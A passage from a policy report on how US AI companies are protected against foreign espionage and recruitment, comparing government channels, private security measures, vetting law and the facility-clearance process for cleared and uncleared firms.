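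DCISE deals only with computer intrusion. The DoD Cyber Crime Center lists its work as incident reports, malware, network threats and tests of companies' defences. A supplier that joins still has to report a suspicious recruiter to the FBI.

### Classified warnings without a classified contract

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gives some critical infrastructure companies classified warnings through a programme that the NISPOM rule calls the "classified critical infrastructure protection program". The programme is based on *Executive Order 13691*, which promotes sharing cybersecurity information with the private sector.

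DHS takes the place of both the sponsoring customer and much of the security staff. The Secretary of Homeland Security chooses the participants and decides whether individual participants are eligible for personal clearances. DHS can then share relevant classified information with them. It also handles security responsibilities similar to those of a facility security officer, according to eCFR, so a participant may not need to hire one for this purpose. The company must cooperate with DHS security officials and follow the rule's requirements for protecting the classified information it receives.

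This is useful when a power company's security chief needs to know that a foreign intelligence service has found a way into a certain kind of control system. The chief can hear the secret part of the warning and then order an unclassified fix, such as replacing the equipment, without telling the engineers why.

An AI company could probably take part if the Secretary wanted it to, but the rule provides no way to apply. The rule has no list of eligible industries, and a frontier developer could argue that it is part of the information technology sector, which the government already counts as critical infrastructure. A small start-up would find it harder to show that anyone else's critical services depend on it.

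The programme's purpose is a more serious limit. The rule authorises sharing "for the purpose of furthering cybersecurity information sharing". That easily covers a warning that hackers plan to steal model weights, but does not obviously cover a warning that an investor or an engineer's new girlfriend is working for a foreign service. DHS lawyers might accept such a warning if the engineer could give that person access to a computer system, as most engineers could, but the company would be relying on a generous reading of the rule.

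Officials who want to give such a warning could instead clear an AI company's head of security under their agency's own authority, which the NISPOM rule leaves intact, and then explain the threat. The main obstacle is that no agency is responsible for deciding which AI companies should get these clearances and briefings.

### How the United Kingdom advises companies directly

In the United Kingdom, the National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic security service MI5, advises organisations outside government on protecting their people, premises and information. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which has the same initials, NCSC, as the American counterintelligence center.

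The two bodies run one programme for early-stage technology businesses and another for researchers, universities and research funders, according to the National Cyber Security Centre's *Protecting the UK's thriving Research and Innovation sector*. A company does not need a government contract to use either. The programme for businesses is the original Secure Innovation. Counter Terror Business reported that British officials developed it in consultation with emerging technology companies. The other four countries adopted it later.

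An American start-up can therefore read much the same advice as a British one, but it lacks an organisation like MI5 behind that advice. MI5 has no powers of arrest, so a British founder can ask it about a strange investor without going to a law enforcement agency such as the FBI. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center has no police role either, but outreach to companies is only one of its many tasks, which include coordinating the government's own counterintelligence and setting policy on clearances and classified information.

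The British arrangement also covers both kinds of threat in one programme, so a start-up can find advice there on both phishing emails and overfriendly investors. In the United States, the same start-up might read a bulletin from one agency, find that it cannot join the programmes of two others, and then call the FBI.

British companies still get less help than a cleared American contractor. Public descriptions of Secure Innovation mention guidance and tools, but not an assigned adviser, a promise to reply to reports, or checks of applicants against government records. The British example shows that a security service can advise uncleared companies on recruitment, but not that it can advise each one individually.

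### Whether help against hacking is better developed

The US government's published advice helps uncleared companies at least as much against recruiters as against hackers. The center's bulletins use real cases to describe front companies, talent recruitment and elicitation, and a security team could build a decent training course from them for free.

The view is right about services to individual companies. If a fake recruiter sends malware to an engineer at a DCISE member company, government analysts can examine it and warn the other members, but DCISE offers no help if the message only invites the engineer to lunch. No American agency runs a comparable programme in which uncleared companies can pool reports of suspicious approaches and get an analyst's opinion.

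A start-up with no defence work, however, gets about equally little of both kinds of help. It can read advisories about hackers and bulletins about recruiters, and it can call the FBI about either. The difference between the two kinds of help is largest for defence suppliers and the few AI companies that the NSA has chosen.

Some of the difference may come from the kind of information being shared. An agency can send a malicious web address to 1,300 companies without accusing anybody, but circulating a suspected recruiter's name carries the same risks that often keep the FBI quiet. Agencies could more safely share the names of front companies and the wording of their offers, as the Justice Department did with the fake consulting firms in June 2026.

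### What is still missing

The table shows what all these channels provide together, leaving out the FBI and anything that the June 2026 memorandum may add.

| Service | Against computer intrusion | Against human recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Threat information | Tailored for DCISE members and the NSA's partners; public advisories for everyone else | Public bulletins |
| Briefings | For DCISE members, the NSA's partners and companies that DHS selects | General outreach, if the center or another agency offers it |
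| A named contact | For DCISE members and the NSA's partners | None |
| Follow-up of reports | DCISE analyses its members' reports | None |
| Help with vetting | Advice on which checks to make | The same advice; no checks against government records |
| Investigation | None; a matter for the FBI | None; a matter for the FBI |

Most entries in the middle column depend on a defence contract or an invitation. A company with neither gets little beyond published advice, whichever threat it faces.

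The advice is also less useful without follow-up on recruitment. If the bulletins work, employees will report more odd consulting offers to their company's security team. The team will then have more names to check but can ask only an understaffed FBI field office about them.

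## What companies do for themselves and where private means run out

The largest AI companies now do part of this work themselves. They have hired former intelligence officers, closed off parts of their offices and told employees to be wary of strangers at conferences. A company with enough money can hire skilled staff and buy monitoring software and commercial research, but it can't buy government files, classified warnings or a search warrant. A start-up can afford only some of what is for sale.

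### Recruits from the intelligence agencies and the FBI

By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people that year for counterintelligence functions, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Ma. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia had hired 16. Reuters compiled the figures using data from Revelio Labs, an outside firm that tracks companies' workforces. Ma does not define a counterintelligence function, so the count may include people who work mostly on hacking or press leaks. It also doesn't subtract people who left.

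Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. At those rates, Anthropic's 33 hires would cost $6.6 million to $16.5 million a year in salaries. A $200,000 salary is about 15 times what DCSA spends on an average cleared facility.

*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes an OpenAI advertisement for a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance. The investigator would piece together evidence from computer logs, access records and interviews, and check suppliers. Base pay is $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised a more junior version of the job, asking for three years' experience and offering $140,000 to $275,000. Anthropic has separate jobs for a threat intelligence engineer, who tracks outside groups that target AI companies, and "internal risk" staff, who conduct sensitive interviews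 with employees.

Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's global head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, according to a Financial Times investigation reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Directors and advisers can help a company reach officials in Washington, but interviewing a researcher about an odd consulting offer is work for investigators, who are hard to find. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security consultancy, told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds supply. His firm benefits from that demand, but the rise in what OpenAI offers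 also suggests a shortage.

### Restricted work areas and monitoring

OpenAI limits which employees can see sensitive algorithms or discuss a project in shared spaces, a practice it calls "information tenting". It also uses fingerprint scanners at its offices and computers that never connect to the internet, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Meta's laboratory for its most advanced AI has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to Constantin.

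SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI also tightened staff vetting, and that it sped up its security changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. DeepSeek had allegedly trained the model on ChatGPT's answers, a method known as distillation. Fingerprint scanners would not have prevented distillation, because anyone with enough customer accounts can collect answers.

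Anthropic requires more than one employee to authorise access to its core datasets, and Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious patterns in employees' activity and document access, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). Facade had been in use for years when Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files. Monitoring may have helped Google find the uploads eventually, but it did not prevent them.

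Rich companies can also neglect precautions they could easily afford. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had warned its leaders about lax security for years (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anybody with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

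OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights, out of the shared repository. One of the sources said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving security infrastructure. That is a large commitment, and it suggests there was a lot to fix.

### Advice on travel, strangers and executives

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google issued advice to staff in 2026, ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars, according to IANS. Some companies discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. The Korea Daily describes OpenAI briefings that cite old Russian attempts to entrap American diplomats, in which agents arrived at hotel rooms with champagne. Employees at top AI companies must use privacy screens on public transport and wipe whiteboards so cleaners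 can't read them.

Such advice costs little, and it probably works best on approaches that already feel slightly wrong. It is harder to apply to chief executives. *Bodyguards aren't enough* (Tuddenham, 2026) argues that they need counterintelligence training as well as physical protection. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an executive may already be emotionally invested in a relationship by the time security staff object. He wants companies to give others a way to step in when the boss won't listen. A security team usually can't do this alone because, as Huxiu points out, it can't overrule an executive. A board could make one director responsible for stepping in, at almost no cost.

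### Commercial intelligence suppliers

Companies can also buy outside research. Strider, one of the better-known suppliers, analyses published material for signs of foreign government activity. Feith cites its discovery of more than 2,700 Chinese research papers on weaknesses in power grids. Such research can also show that an applicant once published with a Chinese military institute, or that an investor has a state-owned parent. It cannot reveal a relationship that left no public trace, and a competent intelligence service would try to avoid leaving one.

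Suppliers with many customers can also connect incidents at different organisations. The security firm Proofpoint could trace the phishing campaign against AI policy experts to one group partly because it sees email traffic at many organisations. A supplier is much less likely to connect in-person approaches to employees at two companies, such as conversations in hotel bars, unless both companies tell it about them.

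Counterintelligence suppliers earn more when their customers are worried. Strider's chief executive told the Financial Times that foreign governments target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. This may well be true, but a company should ask what a supplier has found for similar customers before signing a contract.

### What a company cannot buy

A former CIA officer who joins an AI company cannot look up a job applicant in the CIA's files. Government records on a person may include visa applications, border crossings, earlier investigations and reports from informants. The closest tool available to ordinary employers is E-Verify, a federal system that compares a new employee's details with Social Security and immigration records. It confirms whether someone may work in the United States but does not check whom they know. An impostor using a real person's details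 may pass.

According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more. It also warned that state-backed actors could put pressure on employees after they join. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic described the false applications as having already happened. It told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.

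OpenAI gets some indirect benefit from government vetting when it asks job applicants for a security clearance, because federal investigators have already examined anyone who holds one. This works for a few security staff but would not work for a research team, since most AI researchers have never needed a clearance and foreign citizens ordinarily cannot get one.

No supplier can lawfully sell a company classified reporting on what a foreign intelligence service wants. Intercepted messages might show that a service has told its officers to obtain one company's training methods, or to befriend one engineer. Without that information, a company has to guess which of its secrets the service wants and spread its protection over all of them. Feith told Congress that AI companies face states with "capabilities and intelligence that no private company can match".

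The OpenAI bugging case shows the limits of a company's power to investigate. *OpenAI's Kazoo-Grade Spying Incident* (Uren, 2026) recounts that OpenAI could examine the device, a $13.90 circuit board hidden in toilet paper, and judged that someone might have modified it to encrypt its data. Surveillance video recorded a man behind the television where the device was. But the Justice Department also alleges that the accused engineer used his wife's personal ChatGPT account to research how to build a recorder, and prosecutors say that his computer held hundreds of audio files. Unlike prosecutors, an ordinary employer can't demand a spouse's account records, search a home or compel a witness to talk. In December, prosecutors were still investigating what the engineer meant to do with the files. He has pleaded not guilty.

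A company also sees only the approaches made to its own people. In April 2026, the White House said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American AI models. One developer can find suspicious accounts among its own customers, but it needs information from the government or its competitors to learn that the same operators are targeting other developers too. Competitors could also pool reports about human recruiters, but they would lack the government's means of checking those reports.

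### Legal limits on private vetting

US law restricts how a private employer may use even the information it can get. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company must notify an applicant in writing and get consent before buying a background report, and must provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers with at least 15 staff to discriminate by national origin, race or sex, and immigration law limits discrimination by citizenship. A company therefore can't put only its Chinese-born researchers through extra checks, and a rule against sending single men abroad would risk a lawsuit. Some exceptions apply when a law or government contract requires a clearance or citizenship, but they rarely help a company with no government work. Huxiu reports that some security officers recommend lie detector tests, but the Employee Polygraph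 Protection Act bars most private employers from using them for routine screening. The act allows the tests under strict conditions when a company is investigating a specific loss, such as one from industrial espionage. California, home to many AI companies, adds privacy rules, including a general ban on demanding access to an employee's personal social media.

### What a start-up of 30 people can afford

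A 30-person start-up that hired a senior investigator at the lowest salary OpenAI advertised for the role would spend $7,680 per employee, while a company with 3,000 employees would spend about $77. The start-up would also struggle to keep the investigator busy, since it might get only a few suspicious approaches a year. The table compares what companies of each size can reasonably do, based mainly on how much specialist labour each function needs.

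| Function | Large AI company | Start-up of 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Counterintelligence staff | A dedicated team with former government officers | One manager with part-time responsibility, and a consultant for a few days a year |
| Internal investigations | Its own investigators | An outside lawyer and forensic firm after an incident |
| Monitoring | Custom systems such as Facade | Logs and alerts in the cloud services it already uses |
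| Restricted areas | Separate buildings, scanners and offline computers | A locked room and limits on who can open code and model weights |
| Approval by two people for sensitive data | Yes | Yes, at little cost except delay |
| Travel and social advice | Its own briefings | Free government guidance and an hour's discussion |
| Commercial intelligence | Continuing subscriptions | An occasional report on an investor or partner |
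| Vetting | A specialist team and repeated checks | Identity, references and a commercial background check |

The start-up can therefore afford most of the simple precautions, and some are easier at its size. Thirty people can agree in one meeting to report odd consulting offers to the same manager. The start-up can also decide, without a security department, what to keep out of its published research. Google DeepMind told House lawmakers in 2023 that it was rethinking how it shares its work because of concern about China (The Washington Times, 2024).

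A start-up's main weakness is that a few people have access to almost everything. If the cloud account's administrator is a spy, a two-person approval rule may be the only obstacle, and the administrator may be able to switch it off. The start-up is also less likely to have someone who can tell a foreign intelligence officer from a pushy investor, and needs outside advice for that.

### Who should pay

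There is a good argument that wealthy AI companies should pay for their own protection. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and even $16.5 million a year would be a small expense for it. Its investors profit from its secrets, so they should pay to guard them. The complaints at OpenAI suggest that management's priorities held security back more than a lack of money did. If the government took over protecting these companies, executives might feel even freer to put speed first. The argument doesn't apply to a start-up that can't afford an investigator.

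But investors would bear only part of the loss from a theft. In testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, Feith imagined China's army using a model stolen from an American company to break into US military networks during a crisis over Taiwan. The scenario is speculative, but the economic point does not depend on it. A company deciding how much to spend on security will count its own lost sales and largely ignore harm to everyone else, so even a rich and well-run company is likely to spend too little. In written testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, a witness argued that the tools now used to protect American innovators are no longer adequate to the threats, and urged the government to treat AI companies as critical infrastructure.

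The public bears part of the loss, but that does not show that taxpayers should pay, because the government could instead require companies to spend more, as it requires cleared contractors to appoint a security officer and run an insider threat programme. Voluntary promises are weaker because a company can withdraw them. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic quietly dropped a commitment to strong protection against insiders from its safety policy. Anthropic's recent hiring suggests that it is still working on such protection, but nothing obliges it to keep those people.

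The case for public provision is strongest for services that no company can buy. An AI company could spend ten times as much on investigators and still not learn that a foreign intelligence service had named one of its engineers as a target. A large company can buy ordinary guards, monitoring and staff training itself, so it has no good reason to ask the public for them. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 partly follows this division, since it tells agencies to help willing AI companies with vetting.

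The defence industry's experience suggests that government help need not discourage private spending. By 2015, at least a dozen of the largest defence contractors had their own counterintelligence units, according to FedScoop's *Trending*. Lockheed Martin had set one up in 2011 and later placed staff in each of its business areas. FedScoop linked the growth of these units to closer cooperation with the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor. Those contractors could also lose classified work if they handled security badly, so AI companies without such contracts may respond differently.

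Private spending can also weaken public counterintelligence. AI companies and the FBI recruit from the same small group of experienced officers, and the companies can pay far more. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, had already warned that shifting priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security were eroding the country's counterintelligence capacity. When an agent leaves a half-staffed squad for an AI company, that company becomes safer, but a start-up in the same city may wait longer for the FBI to return its call.

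## One suspicious approach at a cleared and an uncleared company

In this invented example, a stranger contacts two engineers who do similar work, one at a cleared contractor and the other at an uncleared AI company. The biggest difference is whether anyone in government hears about the approach. The companies differ much less in what they can expect to hear back from the government.

### The approach

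A consulting firm that neither engineer has heard of writes to each of them on LinkedIn. The firm says an unnamed client wants to understand how companies train AI models, and it offers $400 for an hour's video call. Both engineers accept. Most of the call is about published research, but in the last ten minutes the caller asks how the engineer's own team filters its training data and which methods it tried and dropped. Both engineers answer vaguely. The money arrives the next day, along with a confidentiality agreement to sign and a suggestion that they talk again over Telegram.

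Official warnings describe all of this. According to the Justice Department, the suspected Chinese agents whose 13 websites the authorities seized in June 2026 also paid well, used Telegram, and relied on contracts and confidentiality agreements to look legitimate. *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application* (Ouellette, 2026) explains to government contractors that the questions typically start with the industry in general and move towards internal processes. The target has probably already given something away by the time they become uneasy.

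A real case at the cleared contractor Lockheed Martin began in much the same way. *Expert Networks*, a 2025 briefing by Pyzynski, one of the company's counterintelligence analysts, describes a finance manager who received an email in February 2023 offering to pay him for an hour-long call. He asked for $100. During the call he learned that the client was in Asia, and the caller wanted to know what it cost the company to build and deliver an F-16 fighter to the US government.

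The email came from an expert network, a business that finds people with inside knowledge of an industry and sells their time to clients. Many expert networks are legitimate, and plenty of their clients prefer to stay anonymous, so neither engineer can be sure that anything is wrong.

### The two companies step by step

The engineer at the cleared contractor holds a personal clearance and works on a classified programme, but the caller asked only about unclassified methods. The last column of the table gives the source of each difference. "Law" means a rule binds only one of the companies. "Resources" means more staff, more money or better systems would reduce the difference. "Habit" means the difference comes from what people usually do and could do differently.

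| Step | Cleared contractor | Uncleared AI company | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the engineer recognise the approach? | Perhaps, after compulsory training | Perhaps, if the company trains its staff | Law and habit |
| Whom does the engineer tell? | The facility security officer | A security team, a manager or nobody | Law; also resources at a small company |
| Must the company report it? | Yes | No | Law |
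| Who receives the report? | DCSA, and the FBI if the contact may be espionage | The FBI, if the company chooses to report | Law |
| Does anyone match it with other reports? | DCSA can compare it with reports from other contractors | Only if someone at the FBI makes the connection | Law and resources |
| What comes back? | Possibly advice from a DCSA representative | Possibly a call from an agent | Resources and habit |
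| Who decides whether to investigate? | The FBI, perhaps after a referral from DCSA | The FBI | None in law; resources affect the result |

### Recognising the approach and telling someone

Compulsory training may help less than the table suggests. The Lockheed Martin manager had held a clearance since 2014 and taken his refresher course every year. He thought the F-16 question was strange but not suspicious, and he meant to carry on unless someone told him to stop. He didn't plan to report the call because he didn't know the rules. The company's counterintelligence staff received an alert and intervened within 48 hours of the contact.

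One case can't show how often training works, and an engineer might be quicker than a finance manager to notice a probing technical question. But the case suggests that a contractor with its own counterintelligence unit has an advantage that the law doesn't provide. The largest AI companies now have such units and warn their staff about strangers, so their engineers may be about as likely as the cleared engineer to recognise the approach, while an engineer at a start-up may never have heard of such approaches.

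The cleared engineer knows whom to tell about the approach. Section 117.8 of the NISPOM rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires both cleared employees and their employers to report. An engineer at the uncleared company might tell a manager who doesn't know what to do next, or mention it to a colleague over lunch.

The cleared engineer also has more to lose by speaking up. A contractor must report adverse information about cleared staff, so the security officer can't promise to keep quiet if the engineer reveals something worse than a $400 payment. The Lockheed Martin manager turned out to have two unreported foreign romantic relationships and a court-ordered deduction from his wages. The FBI interviewed him, an adverse entry was added to his record, and he resigned. The other matters may have mattered more than the call, but a colleague who heard only how it ended might decide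 not to report a similar call.

The uncleared engineer has no clearance to lose, but taking paid outside work may still break company policy. If a manager starts by asking about that, the engineer may not tell them the rest.

### Reporting the call and matching it with others

The cleared contractor must report the call to DCSA, even though the caller asked about unclassified methods and got a vague answer. The rule covers attempts to draw information, classified or not, out of a cleared employee. The security officer must also judge whether the call is possible espionage, which would require a written report to the FBI.

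The uncleared company can tell its engineer not to sign the agreement and never report the approach. Many managers probably would do this, since nothing has gone missing and a report takes time. The largest difference between the two companies is that the law requires only the cleared one to report. DCSA's *Reporting the Threat* calls timely and accurate reports from cleared industry the agency's "primary tool" for identifying foreign attempts to collect information. The government has no comparable supply of reports from uncleared companies.

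The Lockheed Martin case shows why it's useful to have several reports. The manager agreed to report any further approaches, and four came in the next six weeks:

- An American offered paid work with direct access to the client and asked about the skills needed for quality jobs in the defence industry.
- A Pakistani national used WhatsApp to ask about the backgrounds and pay of the company's cost analysts.
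- A second Pakistani national sent a survey about electronic components to his personal email address.
- A South Korean national offered consulting work on cutting the cost of fighter jets.

Each message could pass for routine market research, but together they suggest that somebody was gathering information on how the company makes and prices aircraft. Pyzynski's warning signs include rapid changes of personnel and communication method, as well as LinkedIn profiles that used stock photographs.

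Lockheed Martin could see this pattern because all the messages went to one employee who had agreed to report them. If the firm that sent them had instead written to five people at five contractors, DCSA might have been the only body able to see the pattern. A subcontractor has to tell its prime contractor about certain other reports it makes to DCSA, but not about suspicious contacts. But DCSA's current computer system lacks the analytic tools to identify risks and regional trends easily, according to HSToday's summary of GAO's audit.

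In the invented example, the same firm approached both engineers. The cleared contractor's report goes to DCSA, while the uncleared company's report, if it makes one, goes to the FBI. Someone then has to connect the two reports, which may well happen because the agencies work closely together, but the rule doesn't require the contractor to send an ordinary suspicious contact report to the FBI. If the uncleared company doesn't report the approach, nobody can connect the two approaches, and DCSA may conclude that the firm is interested only in defence work.

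### What comes back and who investigates

Neither company has a right to an answer, and contractors have long complained about this. CDSE's *Lifecycle of the Suspicious Contact Report* (2012), an announcement from the training centre of DCSA's predecessor, said that contractors often asked what happened to their reports. The centre offered them a 30-minute webinar on the process.

The law requires security agencies to analyse some reports. Federal Register (2020), the notice that published the NISPOM rule, says that they "shall conduct an analysis" of what cleared employees report about matters such as their foreign travel and contacts. If the caller turns out to be foreign, the cleared engineer's report may fall under this requirement. But an agency can analyse a report without telling the engineer or the company what it found.

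Contractors as a group get some feedback through case studies that DCSA's counterintelligence office has written from some of their reports. FISWG, a Florida working group on industrial security, has circulated these studies. A security officer can also ask about the report the next time a DCSA representative calls or visits. The uncleared company has no upcoming DCSA visit, so someone there has to keep calling the FBI to ask about its report.

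The FBI decides whether to open an espionage investigation at either company, and most reports won't lead to one. A DCSA official quoted by Air University said the FBI opens an espionage case every 12 hours on average, or about 730 a year. DCSA identified about 2,900 incidents in fiscal year 2025 at cleared companies alone, or roughly four for every new FBI case. The ratio is crude, because one case can cover several incidents and many cases have nothing to do with contractors.

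The cleared contractor's report probably has a better chance because, if DCSA refers it, the FBI may receive an assessment and a list of similar contacts. The uncleared company offers one engineer's account of one call. Even an FBI interview may not establish who was behind an approach. The Lockheed Martin briefing lists the bureau's interview with the manager, followed by "Intelligence interest?"

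### If the target works only on commercial products

Even if the engineer at the cleared contractor works only on a product for ordinary customers, the duty to report suspicious contacts depends on whether the engineer holds a clearance. Some commercial staff hold clearances because they also support a government project, and the example applies to them unchanged.

If the engineer has no clearance, the contractor no longer has a clear duty to tell DCSA, unless the caller was also trying to get into the cleared facility. The contractor must still report possible espionage at any of its locations to the FBI, but its security officer could reasonably decide that one odd call doesn't amount to possible espionage. The contractor is then nearly as free to do nothing as the uncleared company.

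The engineer is also less likely to tell the right person. The rule requires procedures for telling cleared employees what to report, so someone on the commercial side may never have heard of the security officer. But an engineer without a clearance doesn't risk an adverse report, which makes it easier to admit having taken the money.

The contractor still has the officer and a contact at DCSA. The officer can volunteer a report, and DCSA may take it seriously because the agency looks for attempts to obtain sensitive technology as well as classified information. A voluntary report may not have the same protection against a defamation claim as a required one, so a cautious company lawyer might advise against naming anyone. This variation removes most of the legal difference between the two companies. The remaining difference is largely habit, because a company used to filing reports is more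 likely to file one that isn't required.

### If the uncleared company already has an FBI contact

Now suppose the AI company's head of security has worked with an FBI counterintelligence agent before and has the agent's direct number. The agent can check the consulting firm's name and payment account against FBI records, and tell the company whether to end the contact. The agent can also stop the engineer from making things worse. A curious engineer could easily reply to suspicious messages, forward them, delete them, or "turn the tables" by questioning the sender, all of which Pyzynski tells employees not to do.

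This is probably more useful than what many cleared contractors get. A small contractor that deals with DCSA's remote centre might wait longer for a less specific reply. The FBI contact therefore removes most of the difference between the two companies in who receives the report and what comes back, and may leave the uncleared company better off. It also improves the chance of matching the approach to other reports, though the agent may still have to ask DCSA whether any contractors have heard from the same firm.

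An FBI contact doesn't help with the earlier steps unless the agent also briefs the staff. The engineer still has to recognise the approach and tell someone, and the company can still decide not to call. The arrangement also depends on one agent, who may move to another squad or be unable to share what the FBI knows.

A personal contact matters most when the evidence is weak, because a company with only a vague conversation and a $400 payment to report needs an agent who is willing to listen. Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports an incident with much stronger evidence, which led to an arrest and a criminal charge. A company that finds a hidden recorder can expect the FBI to take an interest no matter who answers the phone.

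With both variations, the AI company might well get better help than the cleared contractor. Its engineer's account would reach an experienced agent the same day, while the contractor's security officer was still deciding whether to report the call. But the AI company would owe this to luck and earlier effort, and another company in the same city couldn't demand the same treatment.

### The Google engineer at the gym

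In the real incident closest to the uncleared half of the example, a woman approached an engineer in Google's AI division at a New York gym. She claimed a hometown connection and invited him to lunch. After reporting her to Google's security team, he learned that she was most likely a spy. The New York Times published his account on 2 December 2026, and IANS summarised it.

The first two steps went well because the engineer recognised the approach early and had a security team to tell. He also got an answer, which neither engineer in the invented example can count on. An engineer at a 30-person start-up might have had the same suspicion but nobody who could look into it.

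What happened between his report and the answer isn't public. IANS doesn't mention a government role or say how anyone reached the conclusion. Google's security staff may have worked it out on their own, for example by finding that the woman's story was false or that she had approached other employees. They may have gone to the FBI and received a warning, or the FBI may already have known about her. If the FBI was involved, both it and Google would have reason to keep quiet, so this omission is only weak evidence that the government stayed out of it.

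It also isn't clear whom she was working for, if anyone. The Times found that the threat to American technology companies comes from China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors, so even if she was a spy, she could have been working for any of them. "Most likely" sounds like an inference from circumstances, and the summary mentions no arrest or charge. A second person confirmed the engineer's account, but may have known only what the engineer reported and what he later heard.

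The story probably gives too favourable a picture of how such reports usually end, because an employee who reports a stranger and hears nothing more has much less to tell a journalist.

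## Whether an AI company should seek a facility clearance

A facility clearance suits an AI company that wants classified business anyway, but it is a poor way to protect a commercial laboratory. A company might seek one to get steadier help than the FBI can offer, but it can become a cleared contractor only if someone needs it for classified work. The clearance would probably cover only a few percent of its staff, and most of the researchers whom foreign intelligence services want to recruit would not be covered.

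### Whether a company can enter just for protection

An AI company cannot seek a facility clearance on its own, because a sponsor must need the company for classified work. The NISPOM rule has no requirement about motive, so a company may bid for classified work partly to get the counterintelligence support that comes with a clearance, as long as the work is real.

To keep its clearance, the company has to keep finding classified work. A government training guide cited by MITRE says that a clearance should end after 12 months without classified work or any sign that the company is seeking it. One contractor said that some DCSA representatives allow extra time, while others give 30 days' notice. An AI company whose only classified contract ends could lose its DCSA contact while foreign interest in its models is growing.

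Finding a sponsor is often the hardest part. Agencies tend not to consider an uncleared company for classified work, and the company can't get cleared without that work. Agencies may sponsor a company while it is still bidding, but contractors told MITRE that the DD 254, the form used to justify sponsorship, is rarely issued before the contract is awarded. A large contractor can sponsor the company as a subcontractor instead. Smaller companies said this had cost them part of their profit margin and could give the sponsor access to their intellectual property, which matters to a company trying to keep its training methods secret.

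### The steps and how long they take

The table combines requirements from the eCFR with the best available figures. Most of the figures come from MITRE, and the security officer's pay comes from Anthropic's job advertisement.

| Step | What the company must do | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Find an agency or cleared contractor that needs it for classified work | No reliable figure |
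| Application | Give DCSA records of its structure, ownership and managers | More than half of first submissions have errors or gaps, according to officials |
| Foreign interests | Complete a form, the SF 328, on foreign owners, lenders, customers and suppliers | 138 hours of work on average (range 3 to 300), then an average of 40 weeks to final approval |
| Key managers | Put at least the holders of three required posts through a government investigation | DCSA may grant temporary clearances, normally for up to a year, while it finishes |
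| Foreign control, if any | Agree with DCSA on measures to limit it | Up to three years from application to clearance for a new entrant |
| Security programme | Appoint a security officer, train cleared staff and run an insider threat programme | $220,000 to $340,000 a year for Anthropic's security officer |
| Inspection | Inspect itself at least once a year, certify the results and admit DCSA's inspectors | Recurring staff time |

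These figures are rough. MITRE gathered them mainly from contractors, who have reason to stress delays, and its sample on foreign ownership was small and included many companies with complicated ownership. A company with only American investors might move much faster. But even companies that DCSA already knows can wait months. One large contractor calculated that clearing an additional site took a little over seven months on average, with a range of one to 17 months. DCSA sets deadlines for the company's paperwork, but the rule sets no deadline for DCSA's decision.

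DCSA says that some start-ups can now get a facility clearance faster. DefenseScoop's *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (2026) quotes the agency's chief operating officer, Blake Moore, describing a "5-to-6X decrease" in clearance times. The agency now handles several steps at once and uses AI to sort cases. Moore did not say how long clearances took before, and the faster process is for venture-backed companies that the Pentagon regards as critical suppliers of emerging technology.

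The three required posts are a senior management official, a facility security officer and an official who runs the insider threat programme. One person can hold more than one post, and every holder must almost always be a US citizen. The senior management official is accountable for the whole facility and can't delegate that responsibility to a subordinate. An AI company whose chief executive is not a US citizen may therefore have to put its classified work in a subsidiary run by someone who is.

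DCSA may also require clearances for other people with power over the company, such as a founder who owns a majority of the shares, or it may let the board formally exclude them from classified information. An excluded founder avoids the investigation but can't hear the classified warnings that may be one reason the company wanted a clearance.

A company can save money by keeping no classified material on its own premises. DCSA approves storage separately from the clearance, so cleared staff can read classified documents at a government site or another contractor's. A company that processes classified information on its own computers must appoint a manager for those systems, a job that MITRE says typically pays $119,000 to $164,000.

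### What happens to foreign investors

The measures that DCSA requires to limit foreign control depend mainly on how much power the investor has, and DCSA can combine them:

| Foreign investor's position | Usual measure | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that the investor is kept away from classified information |
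| A right to a board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen with no previous ties to the company or investor joins the board |
| Effective control | Special security agreement | The investor keeps a voice on the board but not a majority, and access to the most sensitive information may need further approval |
| Effective control, where the investor gives up its votes | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens approved by the government cast the investor's votes |

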